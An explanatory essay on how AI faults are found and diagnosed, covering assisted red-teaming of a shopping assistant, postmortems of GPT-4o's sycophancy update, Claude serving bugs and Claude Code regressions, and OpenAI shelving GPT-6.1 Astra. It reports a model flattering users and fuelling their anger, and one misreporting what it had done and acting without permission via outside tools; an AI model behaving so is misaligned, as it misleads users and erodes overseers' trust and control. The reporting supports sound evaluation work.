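Fully automated auditing agents can run far more tests than people, but they may miss a harm that depends on who is asking. Park and colleagues tried combining people and agents. They asked 71 students to look for faults in an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, in varying order. One AI agent suggested tests, another judged whether the assistant had failed, and a third drafted the report.

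The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% without the AI's help to 14.2% with it. Of 248 unaided tests, 11 succeeded, compared with 51 of 310 aided ones. With help, 30 students did better and six did worse, while 35 found nothing in either condition. Students tried a wider range of approaches with help, but as a group they covered every type of fault in both conditions. The AI may therefore add less to a large audit than to a single person's session.

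The students themselves decided whether a test had succeeded, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from finding more faults. In the sessions with AI help, they decided after seeing an AI agent's opinion. Even the tests they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in those sessions, compared with 4.4% in the sessions without help. They may have learned from the AI's suggestions, but they may also have become more willing to call something a fault. Independent graders who didn't know which sessions had AI help could have distinguished between these explanations.

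The AI may well have influenced the students' judgement. When it flagged a fault, they chose the same category as it did 96% of the time. They rated 43% of aided tests as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unaided ones. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports unchanged. One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it".

However, the AI flagged 275 of the 310 aided tests, while the students counted only 51 as successes, which fits some students' complaint that it reported too much. Some said the suggested tests gave them ideas when they had none, while others found themselves copying the style. If every auditor starts from the same suggestions, a company loses some of the variety that it recruited users for. A team could reduce this risk by asking people to write their own tests and judgements before showing them the AI's.

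Park and colleagues also showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and who had taken part, because a low number of privacy faults means little if hardly anyone tested privacy. They also wanted to repeat a test that had found a fault, under the same conditions, after a repair. This requires a record of the whole conversation and the versions of both the shopping assistant and the auditing agents. Otherwise, a fall in the number of faults might only reflect a change in the auditing agents. One practitioner said that the job was becoming to "manage the red teaming agents", meaning the AI that does the testing.

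### Do users see what experts miss?

Users have found faults that companies' tests missed. In Holstein and colleagues' 2019 interviews, one team had spent months on gender and racial bias in its image captions, then learned after release that the system called mosques and synagogues "churches". It is much less clear that users are better than experts at finding faults. None of these studies gave both groups the same system and the same amount of time, then counted what each found. Park and colleagues compared users with AI help to the same users without it.

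The everyday audits can't settle the question either. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so they were unlikely to find suspicions that turned out to be wrong. Millions of people use these systems, so some will notice faults that a team of ten experts missed, even if each user is a much worse auditor than each expert. A company that recruits 45 users for an afternoon doesn't have this advantage of scale.

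To compare experts and users fairly, researchers would plant known faults in a system, including some that only members of a particular group would easily recognise, and give experts and users equal time to find them. The researchers would also count false alarms, which are mostly missing from the collected cases.

The two groups also overlap. At least eight of the 15 everyday audits began with a researcher, a programmer or an engineer. Joy Buolamwini, for example, was working on an engineering project when she found that face-analysis software detected her face only when she wore a white mask. She noticed the fault because it affected her, and she had the training to follow it up with the Gender Shades evaluation.

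## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic miss faults that their users noticed?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several changes that made their products worse, despite checking them beforehand. For some of the faults, no test measured what had gone wrong. Others affected too few requests to noticeably change an average, and in two cases the company went ahead despite a warning sign. Both companies later published postmortems, or reports on how the failures happened, which are unusually frank, but outsiders can check only parts of them.

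### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, between Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's background instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

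OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of training changes. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals are used to score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

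An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while thumbs ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the scores are:

honest: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Training still favours the honest answer. Now suppose another change adds a second signal that scores the two answers as the ratings do and also counts for 20%. The main signal's share falls to 60%, and the flattering answer now scores 0.66 to the honest answer's 0.58. A team that tested each change separately would have seen no problem.

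OpenAI did also test the combined model before release:

- Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly dealt with harm that a malicious user could do. They were not designed to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary people.
- Expert testers spent a lot of time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
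- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the release process.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, among other things, in these tests, and the update had trained the model to improve them. A good result could therefore mean that the answers had improved, or only that the model had learned to please people.

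OpenAI trusted good metrics over a few testers' vague misgivings, and later called this "the wrong call". That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If, for example, one update in ten had a serious behavioural fault, and testers felt uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the rest, an update that made them uneasy would have about a 23% chance of being faulty (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27)). That seems too low to justify abandoning the update, but easily high enough to justify spending another week finding out what was bothering the testers.

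Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is someone's judgement. It had not announced this update, but planned to announce even subtle ones in future and to let volunteers try some models early. The software developer Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation of the incident "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

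### Three bugs in Claude

The faults in Claude in August and September 2025 came from three bugs in the systems that run the model and deliver its answers, not from its training. Anthropic describes the bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Bug | Began | What happened | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4 |
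| Corrupted output | August 25 | Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or made obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Word selection | August 26 | The software that picks each next word sometimes dropped the likeliest one | September 4 |

Users began to complain in early August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had persisted and become more frequent.

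The routing bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary.

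The percentage of requests affected can make a fault like this seem smaller than it is. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at the original rate of 0.8% of requests, someone who sent 50 messages would have had a one-in-three chance of this if each message were routed independently. But the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Their reports therefore contradicted each other.

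If misrouted requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the bug would at first have lowered the overall success rate by only 0.16 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary test set to detect. According to Anthropic, the evaluations also missed the bug because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so it can finish a test task correctly despite a bad step. The company also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served real users. Tests that go to a correctly configured server cannot reveal that users' requests are going somewhere else, however many test cases there are.

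The word-selection bug was hard to find because it behaved inconsistently. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. That bug appeared only under certain settings, and its behavior could change when someone turned on debugging tools. The same question could get a normal answer once and a bad one the next time.

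Anthropic undid that change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. It then noticed users reporting similar symptoms in Claude Opus 3, and undid the change there on September 12. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too, to be safe.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its investigation. They limit how and when engineers can look at conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. These are good rules, but engineers often could not examine a conversation that had gone wrong unless a user had reported it.

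Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, and would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters and switched to a slightly slower but exact method of finding the most likely words. It also planned tools for investigating complaints while preserving users' privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code

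In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into new complaints, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes to the product around the model.

Anthropic made the earliest change on March 4, after some users complained that Claude Opus 4.6 thought for so long before acting that Claude Code seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, which it considered a good trade. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company went back to a higher default. Users who had been happy with the old setting had no reason to write in until it changed. The slight average loss may also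 have hidden a large loss on the hardest tasks, but Anthropic does not publish a breakdown.

The next change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of Claude's reasoning so that Claude can see why it made its earlier choices. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to return to a session after more than an hour away, so it decided to delete the older reasoning once. The bug made the program delete it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of what it was trying to do. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Many also reached their usage limits sooner, and Anthropic believes the bug caused this too.

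This bug got through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only when someone left a session for an hour and then came back, which few tests are likely to imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

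On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Running that offline evaluation before release could have caught the fault, but the team would have needed to look at each evaluation's result separately, because an average could have hidden the drop.

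Some users investigated the faults before Anthropic explained them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Users can keep complete records of their own sessions, so an audit like this avoids the privacy limits on Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in Laurenzo's report, but the symptoms she found fit the causes it gives.

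InfoQ also collected criticism of the postmortem. Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's initial response, which implied that nothing was wrong. One suspected that the company had deleted old reasoning to save money and that its stated reason, shorter waits, was an excuse. Another said that the length instruction was still there after Anthropic had announced its removal. This user had written a script to counteract it and several other problems. InfoQ treats the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one person and the script changes several things at once.

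Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It would also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions, and gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable. As part of the investigation, it gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the deletion bug when using Opus 4.7 with enough of the surrounding code, but missed it when using Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

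The repairs of 2025 concerned the servers, and this time Anthropic could confirm immediately that the servers were working properly. The new faults were in a different part of the system, so they do not show that the repairs had failed.

### Which checks gave a signal

The companies mostly don't say when they confirmed each fault, so the table shows how long each one lasted before the first correction.

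| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Offline and safety evaluations, expert testing, A/B test | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks, release to small groups first | Evaluations, code review, software tests, use by staff |
| Checks that gave a signal | Expert testing, but only a vague one | None reported | Evaluations, for the reduced thinking only |
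| Time to first correction | 3 days | Routing 30 days, corrupted output 8, word selection 9 | Reduced thinking 34 days, deleted reasoning 15, length limit 4 |
| Who found the fault | OpenAI, from user feedback and its own monitoring | Users complained, then engineers found the causes | Users complained, then engineers found the causes |

OpenAI probably acted faster than Anthropic because its fault was easier to see. The update went to everyone within two days, and a user could recognise flattery in a single answer. The bugs in Claude came and went, and each affected different people.

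Users rarely identified a cause, but they kept reporting problems, and some gave examples that engineers could reproduce. Anthropic credits those examples with making the Claude Code repairs possible. Many Claude Code users are programmers, so a company whose product serves the general public should expect fewer reports of that quality.

These faults were missed for different reasons, which need different remedies. Nobody had a release test for sycophancy, and apparently nobody was checking for Thai characters in English answers or for what happened when users returned to old sessions. Adding a test afterwards is easy and should stop the same fault from coming back, but it does little to catch faults that nobody has thought of.

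A metric could have revealed the routing bug, but averaging diluted its effect. The remedy is to break results down by server, hardware and product version, as well as by type of request. Anthropic could then have noticed that one group of servers was giving worse answers without suspecting this particular bug. The complaints of early August were diluted in the same way, and each later bug added different symptoms.

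OpenAI and Anthropic each overruled a warning. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, and Anthropic's evaluations had shown that less thinking made Claude slightly worse. More testing would not have helped much in these cases, because the companies already had evidence and gave it too little weight. A team can guard against this by deciding, before it sees the results, how large a loss it will accept and what it will do if its testers are uneasy. Such a rule is hard to follow strictly when a release is ready, and a team that stopped for every doubt would release very little.

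### Similar accounts

Detailed accounts of this kind are uncommon. An older one is Twitter's explanation of its image cropping, which had also looked fine in the company's first tests. Two more come from OpenAI.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that the habit developed gradually, without the sudden fall in a test score that usually reveals a bug. According to The Deep Feed (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and with GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a bigger increase. OpenAI then found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic that used a "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage that personality had also given higher scores to creature metaphors, and later training spread the habit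 to other conversations. It was mostly harmless, but like GPT-4o's flattery, it came from a reward whose side effect no evaluation was measuring.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding agent, had been getting worse. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large cause, only some smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. A user, johnzfitch, later wrote in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he had traced another bug to a version released on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day, 100 days after the bug's release. It isn't clear how many of the original complaints this bug explains, but it is a good reason not to end an investigation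 just because it has found no large cause.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI did cancel a model's release because of internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The company had planned to bring the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and Codex in October. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

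*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. As far as these reports show, OpenAI has not published the size of the decline or the threshold that the model missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was close.

In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a release. After the GPT-4o sycophancy incident, it promised to change this, and 16 months later deception was one of the reasons a release was blocked. One case is not enough to show that the promise led to this decision.

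OpenAI had also compared successive models in this way before. For GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, it simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

This was an easier case than GPT-4o because OpenAI already had tests for the faults in question. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would catch a fault it had not thought of. Holding GPT-6.1 Astra back may also have had less of a downside than usual, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*.

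### Faults that never become public

When a test catches a fault early enough, the company usually fixes it and has no reason to tell anyone. Zeff called the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra a month earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Tests must also catch many smaller faults that go unreported. OpenAI's goblin postmortem treats a falling test score that points to a particular change as the normal way to discover a bug in a model.

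This makes published incidents a poor guide to how well the checks work. Suppose a company's changes contain 100 serious faults in a year and its checks catch 90, of which it repairs 89 quietly and makes one public. The other ten reach users, and eight of those cause enough complaints that the company has to explain itself. The public then knows about nine faults, eight of which users found, so the checks seem to have caught one fault in nine when they caught nine in ten.

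Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. They could be much worse than in this example, because the public record also leaves out the two faults that reached users unnoticed. Some kinds of fault are especially likely to go unnoticed. A programmer working with a coding agent will often see when its work gets worse. But one commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that when an agent runs unattended as part of a longer process, the same decline may not become apparent until several steps later, when it is much harder to trace.

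## How do teams get from a bad result to its cause?

When a product built on a language model gives a bad answer, the fault could be in the prompt (the team's standing instructions to the model), in the search that finds documents for the model to read, or in the model itself. A team can often find out which by changing one part at a time and running the same cases again. Many practitioners skip this test. It can also point to the wrong part when the parts affect one another.

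### Results that teams cannot use

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most built products on existing models instead of training their own. Their employers ranged from companies with fewer than five people to some of the largest in the United States. The researchers identified ten practices.

| Practice | Participants, out of 19 |
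|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts, such as lawyers who check legal answers | 15 |
| Turning vague goals into criteria they can test | 14 |
| Choosing metrics that are practical and easy to explain | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Holding meetings to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Checking outputs informally, by feel | 12 |
| Turning one-off tests into reusable tools | 11 |
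| Persuading colleagues that evaluation is worth the money | 10 |
| Documenting methods for later projects | 6 |

These were open-ended conversations, so a low number may only mean that a practice didn't come up.

The participants also described five challenges. Ten struggled to agree with colleagues on what an evaluation was for, 13 to define a good answer, and 13 to choose a method. Ten had practical problems such as unreliable connections to the model or too few people to grade answers. Seventeen, the largest group, had results but could not turn them into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

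Participants gave two reasons why it can be hard to trace a bad result to its cause. First, the result can be too vague. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted this but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona or answer length. Second, even a precise score can have many possible causes. One participant listed some of the settings he could adjust and asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another asked what the developers would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how well its answers stick to the source documents. The best reply she got was that they would "monitor for trends".

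Some teams started over, and others released the product with known faults. In Baldassarre and colleagues' survey, a lack of ideas was not the obstacle, but the survey covered all kinds of AI systems, not just products built on language models.

### Microsoft's teams

Large companies have similar trouble. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were adding language models to products. They then emailed a survey to 12,878 staff and got 332 responses, 182 of them about language models. Of the respondents, 76.6% reported putting manual effort into testing, 46.5% said their choice of metrics tended to be ad hoc, and 36.3% said their team lacked proper or consistent evaluation.

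Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures. They write that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. The 76.6% is a share of people, and the 36.3% is the share who reported lacking such mechanisms. The other 63.7% did not necessarily have good mechanisms, since some may have been unsure.

Other answers help explain why diagnosis is hard. About half of the respondents (52.0%) said that complex prompts involve too many variables to test with confidence. Almost two thirds (65.6%) said that evaluations run by language models were unreliable, so teams often had to repeat a test to learn whether a failure was real. Privacy rules also kept engineers, including those at Anthropic, from reading customers' conversations.

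Some difficulties came from people's training. One data scientist described engineers who treated an evaluation like an ordinary software test, which a program has to pass completely. For a language model, 63 failures on a benchmark may just show its limits. An engineer on a team without a data scientist said they didn't know what was going on or how to fix it.

### Repairs without a diagnosis

Practitioners who do have a theory about the cause often don't test it. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to describe what they would do in an imaginary case. In the case, an intern had trained a model to recognise rooms in photographs, to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. The participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused with which, and some example pictures, and had to decide whether it was ready for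 use.

The researchers had built several faults into the case. For instance, the only misclassified kitchen among the examples was the only one with stools, which suggested that the model relied on the wrong objects. The training pictures were glossy images from the web, but blind users would take ordinary photographs at home. Only two participants worried about that kind of mismatch. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or high computer vision experience discussed looking for hidden faults only when the interviewer prompted them.

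In ordinary software, a programmer is supposed to test a hypothesis about the cause of a fault before repairing it. Most of the participants would have gone straight to a repair, retrained the model and looked for an improvement. This is slow and can mislead. If a team adds 500 pictures of kitchens with stools and accuracy rises, the model may have needed pictures with stools, or it may just have needed more pictures of kitchens. Only three participants tested their ideas another way. One would cover everything in a picture that wasn't white and see how the model's answer changed, to learn whether it was using white to recognise kitchens.

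Participants' suspicions also depended on their knowledge. The most experienced tried different model designs and training settings first and looked at the pictures last. Those with less experience concentrated on the data, and one of them said he wasn't familiar with how to improve the model itself. The participants were describing their approach to an invented case, so they may be more careful at work, where mistakes have consequences, or less careful when they have a deadline.

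### Changing one part at a time

Testing a cause takes much less work in a product built on a language model, because a team can change the prompt or the documents without retraining anything. Suppose a company has a chatbot that answers employees' questions from its policy documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) divides such a system's work into four steps: cutting the documents into passages, finding those closest to the question, ranking them again to keep the best few, and having the model write an answer from them.

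The team asks 500 questions and gets 50 wrong answers. It reruns those 50 questions, changing only the document the model receives, from whatever the search found to the correct one. Now 30 answers are right. It then keeps the correct document and revises the prompt, telling the model to quote the relevant rule before answering. Another 12 become right, and 8 stay wrong.

| Right answers, out of 50 | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
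|---|---|---|
| Documents the search found | 0 | Not tested |
| Correct document supplied | 30 | 42 |

The team can reasonably guess that the search causes most of the errors and should be worked on first, but they should check several things before spending a month on it.

Some of the 50 answers may have become right without any change, because the team picked them for being wrong once and the chatbot's answers vary. If 10 are right when the team reruns the original version, supplying the document fixed about 20 answers instead of 30. The team should run every version several times, including the original.

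The empty cell in the table also matters, because it would show how many answers the revised prompt fixes by itself. It might fix 25 of the 50 if the search had found the correct document for many of these questions but ranked it third, and the old prompt made the model rely on the first result. The team could then get half the benefit from a few minutes' work. But the revised prompt might also fix none, because quoting the relevant rule doesn't help when the model has the wrong document.

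So the credit each part deserves depends on a result the team doesn't have. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for tracing failures in AI agents, handles interactions with the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every possible order of the changes. Suppose the revised prompt alone fixes nothing. If the team supplies the document first, that fixes 30 answers, and revising the prompt then fixes 12 more. If it revises the prompt first, all 42 fixes come from adding the document. The average is 36 for the document and 6 for the prompt.

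| Right with the revised prompt alone | Credit to the document | Credit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 6 |
| 12 | 30 | 12 |
| 25 | 23.5 | 18.5 |

The test also didn't cover the 450 answers that were already right. If the revised prompt makes 3% of them wrong, the chatbot loses 13 or 14 good answers, more than the 12 it gained. And the team supplied the correct document by hand each time. No real search will find the correct document every time, so better searching will probably fix fewer answers than this test suggests.

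The model may well be at fault for the last 8, since a model can have the right passage and fail to use it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 such failures in four small models. The most common failure was an answer with no meaningful connection to the passage, which accounted for 61% of the largest model's failures. In another 24%, that model declined to answer or hedged although the answer was there. The leading models are far more capable, so the team should also consider whether its answer key is wrong, the policy document is out of date, or a different prompt would have worked. Running the 8 questions on a stronger model would help tell these explanations apart.

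### When a repair makes things worse

Researchers were diagnosing AI systems this way before chatbots became common. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captioned photographs in three stages. One component listed the things in the picture, another wrote possible captions from that list, and the last chose the best caption. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one component at a time, then ran the rest of the system as usual. This showed how much a better component would help before anyone built it.

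Before any corrections, people were satisfied with 57.8% of the captions. Correcting the list of things raised this to 68.0%, correcting the possible captions to 59.3%, and correcting the final choice to 73.6%. The system's designers had expected the list to matter most, so without the test they might have worked on the wrong part. Correcting all three raised satisfaction to 86.9%, a gain of 29.1 points. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, so on average the interactions between the components made little difference.

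Correcting one component's mistakes can make a system's final output worse. In one image-captioning system, the first component wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the second component rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the activities in the lists slightly reduced overall satisfaction, to 57.1%. A team that saw this might wrongly conclude that the original lists had been fine.

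### Tracing a fault through an agent's steps

An AI agent's failures are harder to diagnose because each step depends on what the agent found in earlier ones. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) had an agent answer questions that required several searches. They changed a fact in the documents from one search, let the agent continue, and tested whether different methods could be used to trace the error to that search.

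In 51 wrong answers, the error was in the second search. A language model that read the transcript identified the faulty search 49% of the time. Repairing one search and leaving the others unchanged identified it 59% of the time, which was not significantly better. Both methods used the correct final answer, which a team investigating a real complaint may not have.

Repairing one search and letting the agent redo every later step identified the faulty search only 14% of the time, probably because the method started with the first search. When the agent redid the later searches, it got clean documents for the second one too, so the answer became right and the method identified the first search as the cause. A team using this method can conclude only that the fault lies at the repaired step or later. Working backwards from the last step would avoid this particular mistake.

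Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a transcript alone can't establish why an agent failed, because something that appears before a failure may have nothing to do with it. They recommend saving the agent's state partway through a task, changing one thing in the history it sees, and letting it continue.

A run restored from a saved state can differ from the original even when the team has changed nothing. One test used saved states from 24 simulated tasks, with a simple program in place of a language model. When the simulated tools failed at random 20% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 20 of the 24 tasks, although the restored copies always agreed with one another. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every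 difference. None of the differences changed a task's final score, so it is unclear how much they would matter in practice. But teams should check that an unchanged restored run matches the original before using restored runs to look for a cause.

### Three strategies

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three ways to close the gap between results and improvements, which they base on their more successful participants and on earlier research:

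- Plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each part, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice the failure, and what it could adjust.
- Keep a record of what testers notice and what each change did, and ask experts to explain why an answer is wrong instead of only marking it wrong.
- Change one thing at a time and measure the effect before changing anything else.

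All three strategies are sensible, but the interviews support them only weakly. The best example of planning comes from a participant who linked every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product did not meet. Another participant's team built its testing tools before the product's features and reported that keeping records had saved weeks. The strategies seem to have helped him, but he still asked how to use evaluation results to inform decisions and said his team's approach was not yet formal.

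One way to find a cause is to change one thing at a time. Anthropic's engineers found a harmful instruction in Claude Code by removing one line at a time. The interviews provide weaker evidence for this strategy. They describe a team that often failed to isolate a problem and threw everything out, which shows why isolating problems matters but not that changing one thing at a time works.

The strategy can also miss repairs that work only in combination. If the company with the policy chatbot had revised its prompt first and seen no improvement, it would have gone back to the old prompt. After improving the search, it might never have tried the revised prompt again, and the 12 answers that needed both changes would have stayed wrong.

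### Checking by feel

Twelve of the 19 participants began with what practitioners call vibe checks, trying the product on whatever came to mind and judging whether the answers felt right. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good method.

Van der Maden and colleagues consider informal checking a necessary adaptation. A language model can give many acceptable answers to one question, users disagree about which is best, and standard benchmarks may have little to do with a particular product. They think informal checks reveal things that metrics miss and help teams decide what to measure. One participant, for example, worked out what he disliked about certain outputs and turned this into criteria. Another, who was building a writing assistant, kept a huge spreadsheet scoring each prompt out of ten for how much its dialogue sounded like the character.

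Others treat manual checking as a stage that better methods should replace. Van der Maden and colleagues recount that Zhou and colleagues studied people who evaluated text-generating systems before the boom in language models, and described them as being in an "in-between phase". Nahar and colleagues present manual judgement as slow and sometimes inconsistent, and note that some of Microsoft's solutions reduce the need for it. They also found teams making the opposite mistake of using a language model to judge things that an ordinary program could check exactly, such as whether code had valid syntax.

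Teams may rely on informal checking only because they lack time, or because new tools take too long to learn, as one participant complained, so the fact that it is common does not show that it is necessary. There is also reason to want something better. Van der Maden and colleagues identify vague impressions as one of the two causes of the gap, and OpenAI's overruled testers had only a vague impression to offer about GPT-4o. Informal checks also miss problems that the people doing them tend to overlook. The team with the patronising chatbot had noticed nothing wrong until someone unlike them tried it.

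Still, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Van der Maden and colleagues also want teams to check more systematically and agree that better metrics would be valuable. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 54.4% of respondents had already combined subjective measures with objective ones. The most sensible approach is probably to use informal checks to find possible problems, then test for those problems on a fixed set of cases.

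### Turning impressions into a test

In April 2026, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues tried to formalise these checks in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums and videos. They concluded that people who check by feel personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answer.

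The researchers then automated both. A language model takes a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning to program, and rewrites standard programming problems as that person might ask them. Two models answer, and LLM judges compare the answers on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work. If only one answer is correct, it wins automatically.

Adding information about the user to the problems could reverse the result. On the original problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B only 3% of the time when the judges took the beginner's point of view. On the rewritten problems, it won 77% of the time. Rewording the problems without adding anything about the user made almost no difference (6%). GPT-5.1 often gave short answers by default, while the smaller model explained more, like a tutor. A team that tested only the original problems might have blamed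 GPT-5.1 for being unhelpful to beginners, even though nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was a beginner.

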